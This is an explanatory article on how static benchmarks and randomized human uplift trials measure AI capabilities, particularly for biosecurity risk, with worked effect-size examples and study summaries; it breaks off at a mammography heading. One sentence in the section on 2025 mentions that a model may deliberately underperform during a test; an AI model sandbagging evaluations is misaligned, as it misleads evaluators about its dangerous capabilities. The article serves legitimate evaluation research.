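# Static benchmarks and human uplift trials in measuring AI capabilities

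## What benchmarks and uplift trials measure

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to an AI model, with no human user involved, and score against predetermined answers. A human uplift trial is an experiment, usually randomized, that measures how much people's performance on a task changes when they have access to an AI system. AI developers, governments and outside researchers use both to judge what a model can do, and in particular whether it could help someone do serious harm. Unlike a benchmark score, the result of an uplift trial depends on what participants ask the model, which answers they believe and how well they would have done without it.

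### Static benchmarks

Most benchmarks look like exams. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and leading models already scored over 90% on it when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out. Benchmarks are practical because every model answers the same questions under the same conditions, so evaluators can compare scores across models and years. They can also rerun the test whenever a new model appears.

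*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes any evaluation as a function E: X → Y, where X is the evidence the evaluator accepts and Y is the resulting judgement, such as a score or a pass. For a static benchmark, X contains only the model's final answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure anything a user might do before or after the model answers.

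A benchmark score can be misleading even as a description of the model. Test questions sometimes leak into a model's training data, and a high score then partly reflects memorization. Most developers do not track or disclose such leakage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As models improve, a benchmark can also become saturated, meaning scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models or no longer rules out a danger.

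### Tests of agents

Agent tests fall between exams and trials with human participants. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a memory store, so that it can plan and take steps towards a goal with little human help. Engineers call the tools and the connecting code "scaffolding". In WebArena, a widely used agent test, the model operates web pages; in OSWorld, it operates a computer's desktop and files. Each click or file edit changes what the model encounters next, which is what Xuan and colleagues mean by interaction. Their definition does not depend on the number of turns. A short task with a single tool call can be interactive if the result of the call changes what follows, while a dialogue of ten prompts written in advance is not.

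Evaluators usually score an agent by whether it reached the goal, such as submitting a form or fixing a bug. Xuan and colleagues mapped a range of existing tests and found that many record the agent's whole path but grade only the outcome. In biology, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that agents have beaten the median human expert on tests of laboratory automation and DNA fragment design. These tests measure the standalone model, meaning the model working by itself. The experts only provide a score for comparison, so the tests don't show what a person would achieve with the same model as an assistant.

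### Uplift trials and their control groups

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift trials. They define an uplift trial as one that measures how much access to AI changes people's performance compared with how the same people would have done without it (the counterfactual). Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual directly, because a person can do a task for the first time only once, so they use a second group of people who work without AI.

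Uplift trials randomly assign participants to work with or without access to the AI. If participants could choose, the curious and technically able would tend to pick the AI, and their better results would be partly due to those traits. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, motivation and traits nobody thought to measure, which leaves the AI and chance as the main explanations for any difference in results. That difference reflects the effect of having access to the AI, since it includes the results of participants who barely used it. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, call this the intent-to-treat effect and ask researchers to report it separately from the effect on those who actually used the system.

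The control group works without the AI system under test. Its members may usually search the internet as they normally would, but practice varies. Paskov and colleagues heard of teams that allow only basic search or non-AI tools, and of others that give the control group access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee said that the effect is "always relative to something" and gave the example of programming, where editors already completed lines of code before the coding assistant Copilot arrived.

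The choice of comparison can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose 25 of 100 novices complete a difficult task with a new model, 20 of 100 with last year's model, and 10 of 100 with a search engine. The new model adds 15 successes per hundred over search but only 5 over its predecessor. Both figures are correct. A policymaker can use the first to see how far AI has extended what novices can do, and a developer can use the second to see what this release would add to tools already in circulation. Readers cannot tell from the word "uplift" alone which comparison a writer means. Always comparing with last year's tools can also hide a large total increase because each step looks small, a danger another interviewee likened to boiling a frog.

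The word "uplift" is slightly misleading because it suggests improvement, whereas access to AI can leave performance unchanged or make it worse. Kelly and colleagues therefore prefer the neutral "treatment effect", while Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer but keep it as the established label. Institutions also use the word differently. Kelly and colleagues found that the research institute RAND used it for any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help given to people with harmful aims. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the change from one version of a model to the next. The plainest and most useful definition is the change in people's performance that access to an AI system causes, whether positive, negative or zero, compared with what they would otherwise use.

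### How to state the size of an effect

If 25 of the 100 novices with the new model succeed and 10 of the 100 with only the search engine do, researchers can report the result in three ways.

The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, or 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 25% ÷ 10% = 2.5. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. Here it means the chance of success.) The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are the number of people who succeed over the number who fail. The odds are 25/75 with AI and 10/90 without it, so the odds ratio is (25/75) ÷ (10/90) = 3.0.

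All three numbers describe the same 200 people, yet "three times the odds" sounds like more than "2.5 times as many successes". The odds ratio always overstates an effect relative to the risk ratio, as Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, and the gap between the two ratios widens as the outcome becomes more common. Risk ratios can also mislead. *What's the Risk*, a 2020 primer, contrasts rates of 0.1% and 0.2% with rates of 45% and 90%, which both give a risk ratio of 2.

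| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 45% | 90% | 45 points | 2.0 | 11.0 |

AI doubles the success rate in both the second and third rows. Reading the odds ratio in the third row as "eleven times as likely to succeed" would overstate the ratio of the success rates by a factor of more than five.

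Ratios tend to be more stable than differences across groups that start from different success rates, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 guideline. But the guideline also warns that a ratio alone can make an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare. CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting randomized trials in medicine, therefore calls for both an absolute and a relative figure whenever the outcome is a yes or a no. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also asks for a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval.

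If researchers ran the same trial many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for the difference in the invented trial runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points, so 200 people are enough to indicate that the AI helped but too few to show whether it helped a little or a lot.

For dangerous tasks, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people with conventional tools alone. In the invented trial, U equals the risk ratio, 2.5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and U becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, however, this can happen by chance. If 2% of people could do the task without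 AI, a control group of 50 would produce no successes about 36% of the time, and a single success in the AI group would then make U infinite.

Vaccaro and colleagues add a companion measure, S = HAI/max(H, AI), which divides the performance of people using the AI by that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. If the model alone succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts at the novices' task, S would be 25/40, or about 0.63. The novices would have done worse with the AI than the AI did alone, even though it helped them a good deal.

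### Why the question became pressing in 2025

For some years, developers could use benchmarks to argue quickly that a model was not dangerous. They could say that a model that knew less about handling viruses than a trained virologist could hardly coach a beginner through the work. This argument was always weak, because evaluators may fail to elicit everything a model can do, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model may deliberately underperform during a test. But it broke down because models' scores rose.

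The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. For each question, the test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The experts who set the human standard had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, on questions from their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the scores as 43.8% for o3 and 22.1% for the virologists.

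Similar results have appeared on other tests. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled between the models of November 2022 and those of April 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a forecast by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, who expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but testing then found that it already had.

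None of this showed that a beginner with o3 could do virology. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gave the 94% figure and, in the same passage, called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". But benchmark results were no longer reassuring. Luca Righetti, who had helped to run a laboratory trial with novices, wrote in a February 2026 post for the evaluation organisation METR that because models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, benchmarks alone are not enough to assess the risk, and tests with people are also needed.

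### Two meanings of "sustained"

Zhang and colleagues, who had tested novices on computer-based biology tasks, made a similar call the same month. They concluded that the field needs "sustained, interactive uplift evaluations alongside traditional benchmarks". "Sustained" here mainly refers to the length of the interaction. Their participants could work for up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks, which they contrast with benchmarks that test a model's knowledge with a single query. Righetti proposes repeated testing, with new randomized trials about every six months to check what the benchmarks indicate in between.

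Long interaction matters because some of an AI system's effects on its users take time to appear. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) distinguishes behaviours that become worrying only through repetition from behaviours that appear only after several turns of conversation. A test with one prompt would miss both. Useful help may also take time to appear, if a novice needs hours of failed attempts before asking the right question.

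Repetition matters because each trial measures how particular models affect what particular people can do at one moment. Researchers cannot learn from a single 13-hour study what next year's model will do for a novice, and they learn little about a week of work from a 20-minute quiz, even if they rerun it every quarter. Repetition is also where trials compare worst with benchmarks. As one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, reviewers may well ask why a study did not try some other model, but the team cannot rerun it without recruiting a new group of participants.

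## Why a high benchmark score may not help a user

Researchers recruit participants for uplift trials because benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well people do with a model. Predicting people's success from a score assumes that if a model correctly answers questions about a task, people who have the model will succeed at the task. Several things have to go right between a correct answer and a person's success, and a static benchmark tests only some of them.

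### From a correct answer to a finished task

The user first has to describe the problem, which an expert has usually already done in a benchmark question, in technical terms and with the relevant details. Suppose a beginner's cells have died in the dish. An expert writing a test question would give the cell type, the temperature and the time since the last change of nutrient liquid, knowing where such problems tend to start. The beginner may type only that the cells are dead. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that benchmarks such as the VCT do not show whether novices can elicit the expert-level answers a model can give.

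The model then has to answer the beginner's wording correctly, but its benchmark score reflects its accuracy on the expert's wording, often with the possible answers listed. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is different from picking it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Batalis, a biochemist, adds that a model may be good at finding errors that testers have planted in published protocols without being able to help someone work out why their own experiment failed. The user's mistake may be something they did at the bench and never wrote down, whereas a planted error is in the text.

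A correct answer helps only if the user recognizes it as correct and follows it. Unlike an evaluator, the user has no answer key, and may get good and bad suggestions in the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that standalone models often scored higher than novices using models, so some of what the models could contribute never reached the novices' final answers.

The user must also carry out the advice, which a written quiz doesn't require. Laboratory work takes manual skill and a feel for materials that people mostly acquire through practice. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial with novices, compares the gap between a quiz and laboratory work to the gap between memorizing a driver's manual and driving in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

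Finally, a model may be able to do the separate steps of a task without being able to combine them. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and copy the result in living cells. The models could simulate many of the individual operations but did not reliably assemble them into a workable plan. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required a protocol. Failures usually came from errors that an experienced molecular biologist would have caught in a routine check, and rarely from missing basic knowledge. The models would probably have scored much higher on a test of only the individual operations.

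### An invented example

Suppose a novice has a 0.7 chance of describing a problem well enough, the model has a 0.9 chance of answering that description correctly, and the novice has a 0.7 chance of recognizing and following the advice and a 0.5 chance of carrying it out. These numbers are invented. If the novice succeeds only when all four steps succeed, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 22%.

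If the developer then released a model that was right 99% of the time, it would make only a tenth as many errors. That would look impressive on a benchmark, but the novice's chance of success would rise by only about 2 points. Even a perfect model would raise it to no more than 24.5%.

| Model | Describes problem | Model is right | Follows advice | Carries it out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
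| Original | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22% |
| More accurate | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Perfect | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 24.5% |
| More accurate, and asks for missing details | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 31% |

The last row shows one way the simple calculation goes wrong. It assumed that a better model improves only the second number, but a better model may also ask the novice for missing details or work out what a clumsy question means. There is some evidence of this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed conversations from the laboratory trial and found that models from mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts much worse than models from 2026 did. Two models with the same score on expert-written questions could therefore differ considerably in how much they help a beginner.

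Real users also try again. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, a novice who made three attempts would succeed about 53% of the time. Someone in the control group with a 15% chance per attempt would succeed about 39% of the time, so the uplift would grow from 7 percentage points to 14. In practice, attempts are not independent, since a novice who has misunderstood the task is likely to repeat the mistake.

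The steps are also not independent. A novice who describes problems well probably also judges advice well. If the same 70% of novices could do both, overall success would be about 32% instead of 22%. The laboratory trial shows a similar pattern across whole tasks. According to Active Site, 69% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, 16% at molecular cloning and 18% at producing a virus. If the tasks were independent, about 2% of the group would have completed all three, but 5% did, presumably because people who succeeded at one tended to succeed at the others.

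### A chain with real numbers

Rodriguez and colleagues also recorded how far people got in the cloning task. The 77 novices with access to AI had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17, choose a method for joining them, and then do the lab work. Sixty requested materials. In their last attempt, 33 used the right fragments, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 77 succeeded at the task.

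| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to AI | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Multiplying these shares gives exactly the overall success rate of 16%, because each share counts only people who passed the stage before.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the bench work, that count made the bench work look like the main obstacle. Choosing fragments requires only sequence analysis, which ought to suit a language model, yet the models often gave wrong advice. Active Site had picked these models for their scores on three biology benchmarks, one of them about cloning.

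If a newer model had raised the share using the right fragments from 55% to 95% and nothing else had changed, about 21 of the 77 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, since people who chose the wrong fragments may also have been worse at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how those people would have done with the right ones. But their finding weakens the view that only a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back, and they expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

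### What people could do anyway

Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the control group's success rate, so none of the rates given so far is an uplift. If 22% of novices succeed with the invented model and 15% of the control group succeed with a search engine, the uplift is 7 percentage points. If 22% of the control group also succeed, the uplift is zero, even though the model's benchmark score is the same. In the real cloning task, 16% of the group with AI and 18% of the control group succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

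Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies compare at least three conditions, which are people with conventional tools, the model alone, and people with the model. A static benchmark tests only the model alone. Many biology benchmarks add a score for human experts, but they still lack a control group of users with conventional tools. A virologist's score shows how the model compares with a virologist, whereas a novice's uplift depends on what that novice could have found without AI. If a model gets much better at explaining what any good textbook already explains, its score can rise without helping anyone do more than before.

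### Saturation and leakage

Saturation and leakage are problems even when the goal is only to measure the model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are still low, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may yet pull ahead.

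One index of saturation compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test of n questions, the estimated uncertainty in the difference is SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]. Dividing the difference by this uncertainty gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores converge. On a hypothetical test of 400 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 92%, S is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 75% instead, S would be 0.03.

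By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. The exact count depends on the formula's debatable use of √n where ordinary sampling error would use n. Using n would make the uncertainty much smaller and reduce the index in the first example from 0.86 to 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in their original category, out of five, but their ranking hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

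Benchmarks have saturated especially fast in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that all the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk had saturated rapidly, including some designed to measure practical laboratory skills. It also cautions that benchmarks almost always omit real-world complications, so it is hard to know what their saturation implies about danger.

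*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND analysis of individual tasks, uses item response theory. This method estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The information a question provides about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), so a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is about 25 times as informative as one with a 99% chance.

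Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks, which test knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, are no longer informative. But some hard tasks still separate the models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. A model may improve a great deal on these few tasks while its average score barely moves. The finding gives some reason to take recent progress seriously as a warning, but the link to real-world risk is a theoretical judgement about the tasks, not a measurement of what people managed to do with the models.

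Evaluators can respond to saturation by writing harder tests, as *BenchBench-Cloning* illustrates, or by getting more information from old questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated once the three strongest reference models answer it correctly on their first attempt. It uses pairwise judging, which compares models' answers with each other instead of only marking them right or wrong. This helps estimate the models' abilities, but it helps less under stricter definitions of saturation. The difficulty extends beyond biology. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

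Leaked questions can inflate a model's score. If 30% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and the model answers all of those and 85% of the rest correctly, it will score 89.5%, although its accuracy on new questions is 85%. Leaks can also compromise tests with people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

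Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test questions private did little to prevent saturation, whereas having experts curate the questions helped. The first finding is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Private questions may protect a benchmark from memorization without stopping models from mastering the subject.

In the invented example, replacing the inflated 89.5% with the true 85% would lower the novice's chance of success by only about one point. A new, hard and completely secret benchmark would give a better estimate of the model's accuracy, but it would not measure the other steps.

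### When a benchmark underestimates the user

Most of the missing steps described so far can make a high score overstate how much a model helps a user. Zhang and colleagues stress that a score can also understate this help. A single benchmark query doesn't measure what a person can achieve by reporting what went wrong and refining a plan over several hours, or by putting the same question to several models and investigating where the answers differ.

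*BenchBench-Cloning* reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the protocol tasks on a typical attempt, but solved 36 of the 50 tasks (72%) at least once in ten attempts. With ten attempts, a user could get far more from the model than the single-attempt score suggests, but only if they could pick out the sound plans from the many faulty ones. The benefit of repeated attempts therefore depends heavily on whether the task gives feedback. A crash shows immediately that something is wrong with software, while a flawed laboratory plan may look fine until days of work have failed.

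Refusals can also lower scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested standalone models on a long virology task, they scored every refusal as zero. A determined user might rephrase the request or switch to another model. A low score that comes largely from refusals shows how the model responds to a plain request, but it is weak evidence of what a persistent user could obtain.

### What benchmarks are good for

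Benchmarks are comparable across models and much quicker to repeat than uplift trials, which can take months to plan, run and analyse. Evaluators can also run them before a model's release, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did with four static benchmarks on an unreleased version of a model. The scores help researchers decide which models to test in an uplift trial.

*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Burnham, 2026) argues that a good benchmark is about more than whether AI can do a specific task. Batalis warns against overreading results but does not mean this as a criticism of the evaluations themselves. A test of whether models can spot errors in protocols is a good test of that skill, and evaluators can add other tests for the skills it leaves out.

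A low score can support a stronger conclusion than a high one. In the invented example, the novice's overall chance of success cannot exceed the chance of success at the least likely step. If the model were right only 2% of the time about something the novice could not do without it, the novice would succeed in at most 2% of attempts, however skilled at lab work. A model accuracy of 99% does not guarantee any minimum success rate, because any other step can still fail.

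Evaluators who want to use a low score to rule out a risk have to account for users who try repeatedly. A model that is right 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. The score therefore has to stay low over many attempts, with good elicitation and without refusals lowering it. The 14 cloning tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve in ten attempts come closer to meeting this standard than its single-attempt score does, although a user might still solve some of them with another model's help.

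Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmarks to forecast uplift between trials. They would fit the regression U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is an estimate of how much uplift changes with that score. Researchers could then predict the uplift from a minor new version and reserve human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. Estimating the coefficients requires results from many comparable trials, and a saturated benchmark adds almost nothing to the forecast because its score hardly changes between models. The relationship may also shift as models get better at handling poor prompts, and a formula fitted to 2025 trials would then underestimate the uplift from later models.

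## Experiments comparing a model alone with people using it

A few experiments have scored both a model and its users on the same tasks. A full comparison needs results for people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. Comparing their scores with the model's own score shows how much people add or lose. If they lose a lot, better users or a better interface could get more out of the same model. Researchers call it synergy when people with the model do better than both people alone and the model alone.

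*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments that show why the results for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI all matter. The experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. At classifying images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI helped on both tasks, but participants judging reviews would have done better to accept its every suggestion, while those classifying birds with its help beat its score by 17 points. The AI's own score was the same on both tasks, so it could not have been used to predict this difference.

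### A trial with judges

The comparison is harder when the correct answers are unknown. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such cases and applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail from an arrested person or release them without a deposit.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is releasing someone who then misses a court date or commits a crime, and a false positive is requiring bail from someone who would have done neither. The method scores decisions by R = FN + ℓ × FP, where FN and FP are the shares of all cases with each mistake, and ℓ is the weight given to an unnecessary bail order relative to a mistaken release. Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives, because they never see how someone who had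 to post bail would have behaved without it.

Random assignment gets around this problem. On average, the share of people who would behave well if released is the same whether or not the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The judge either correctly releases each of these people or unnecessarily requires bail. If the AI reduces correct releases by two per hundred cases, it must add two unnecessary bail orders per hundred. Researchers can calculate how the AI changes the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself, provided that the recommendation affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. For the AI alone, the method gives only a range, because the outcome is unknown when the judge required bail but the AI would have released the person.

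The interim data cover 1,891 cases. In a random half of them, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the formula from 70% to 75.5% of cases but did not significantly change the error rate. Both the formula alone and Llama 3, a language model given the same information, would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. So the judge's frequent disagreement with the formula in this trial was not simply a failure to use good advice.

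### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models alone, people alone and people using models on an ordinary benchmark. It took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, after screening out faulty ones, and recruited 650 online workers in the United States. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned ten cents per correct answer and could write any prompts they liked, but they could not paste in the question. A random half had to try each of the nine questions before using the chatbot, and the rest could use it immediately.

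The researchers also put every question to each model alone 50 times in each of several formats. In the letter-only formats, which many leaderboards use, the model could reply only with A, B, C or D. In the free-text format, it could answer at any length, as it would for a user. The table gives results for participants who could use the chatbot immediately. Its letter-only scores come from the version that included five example questions.

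| Model and subject | People alone | People with model | Model alone, free text | Model alone, letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: elementary maths | 78% | 92% | 99% | 74% |
| GPT-4o: high school maths | 41% | 70% | 85% | 49% |
| GPT-4o: college maths | 28% | 52% | 73% | 44% |
| GPT-4o: physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o: moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama: elementary maths | 81% | 86% | 88% | 43% |
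| Llama: high school maths | 45% | 62% | 64% | 30% |
| Llama: college maths | 40% | 46% | 41% | 30% |
| Llama: physics | 46% | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| Llama: moral scenarios | 79% | 72% | 49% | 31% |

Using GPT-4o clearly improved people's scores in mathematics and physics, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone in free text. Llama's users did about as well as Llama alone, except on moral scenarios, where they did much better. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's lead over Llama was about 25 points in free text, but 9 points among these users and 5 points among those who had to try each question first. The models' standalone scores therefore overstated the difference between them for users.

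The difference between standalone scores and users' scores also depended on the test format, averaging 21 points in the letter-only format and 10 points in free text. Letting the models write out an answer therefore removed about half of the difference, without any change in the users. Free-text scores still predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly. The correlation was 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected about 0.9 if users and the standalone model had the same underlying accuracy on each question. The correlation between free-text scores and the uplift on each question was 0.26.

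To find out where answers went wrong, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% matched the benchmark procedure, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. The researchers also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o alone had answered the question correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out information or asked a related but different question.

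Users also corrected the models' mistakes. Some reached the right answer on questions that the model alone almost always got wrong, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had given the right answer at some point. Some of these right answers must have been lucky guesses, since most questions had few options. Participants who tried each question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

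Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data and concluded that people with GPT-4o outperform GPT-4o alone. They give standalone accuracies of 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, which match the averages of the letter-only scores in the table when weighted by the number of questions in each subject. With the same weighting, the free-text scores average 87% and 64%, and the models' users average about 78% and 69%. GPT-4o's users therefore beat the model only when it could not write out its reasoning, whereas Llama's users did better than both Llama in free text and people alone (61%). The evidence for synergy is therefore much stronger for Llama, the weaker model.

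The reanalysis also suggests that working well with AI is partly a separate skill. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each participant's ability alone and with AI, using item response theory to adjust for question difficulty. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, though it was 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone instead of three. Participants whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the AI had and needed did better with it, but not significantly better alone. This result is observational and may only mean that clear prompts get better answers.

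### Medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had to work out what to ask, unlike ChatBench participants, who started with a prewritten question. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them up to two of ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, as a real patient's account might.

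Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best response to each scenario, and four others had independently listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of those conditions counted as correct. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses per group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

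Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it named one in at most about 48% of cases.

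Participants often gave the models incomplete information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The user supplied more symptoms later in seven of those 16. The models also responded inconsistently to similar wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

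More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A user with no medical training has little basis for choosing between a serious explanation and a harmless one when a model offers both.

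The 60-point gap in naming conditions may exaggerate the practical loss, because what a patient does next matters more than the name of the illness. Participants across all groups chose the right response about 43% of the time. Those with access to AI would have gained only about 13 points if they had followed the models' standalone recommendations exactly. Better communication would have helped, and so would better medical judgement from the models. The study also used written descriptions of common conditions, and people who are actually ill may describe symptoms differently or try harder.

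Scores on exam questions did little to predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions related to a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on that scenario. Tests with simulated patients did not reproduce the results with human users either.

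*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that evaluations miss the work of turning an experience of illness into a question. Doctors do this work by taking a patient's history, but a model that waits for a well-formed question leaves it to the patient. The paper cites a classic outpatient study in which, for 66 of 80 new patients, doctors reached the diagnosis they ultimately accepted from the referral letter and history alone.

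The control groups may also help explain why ChatBench found an uplift and the medical trial did not. People answering alone in ChatBench were told not to use outside tools, whereas the medical control group could use the internet. Some of the ChatBench uplift may therefore reflect help that a search engine could also have given.

### Mammography screening

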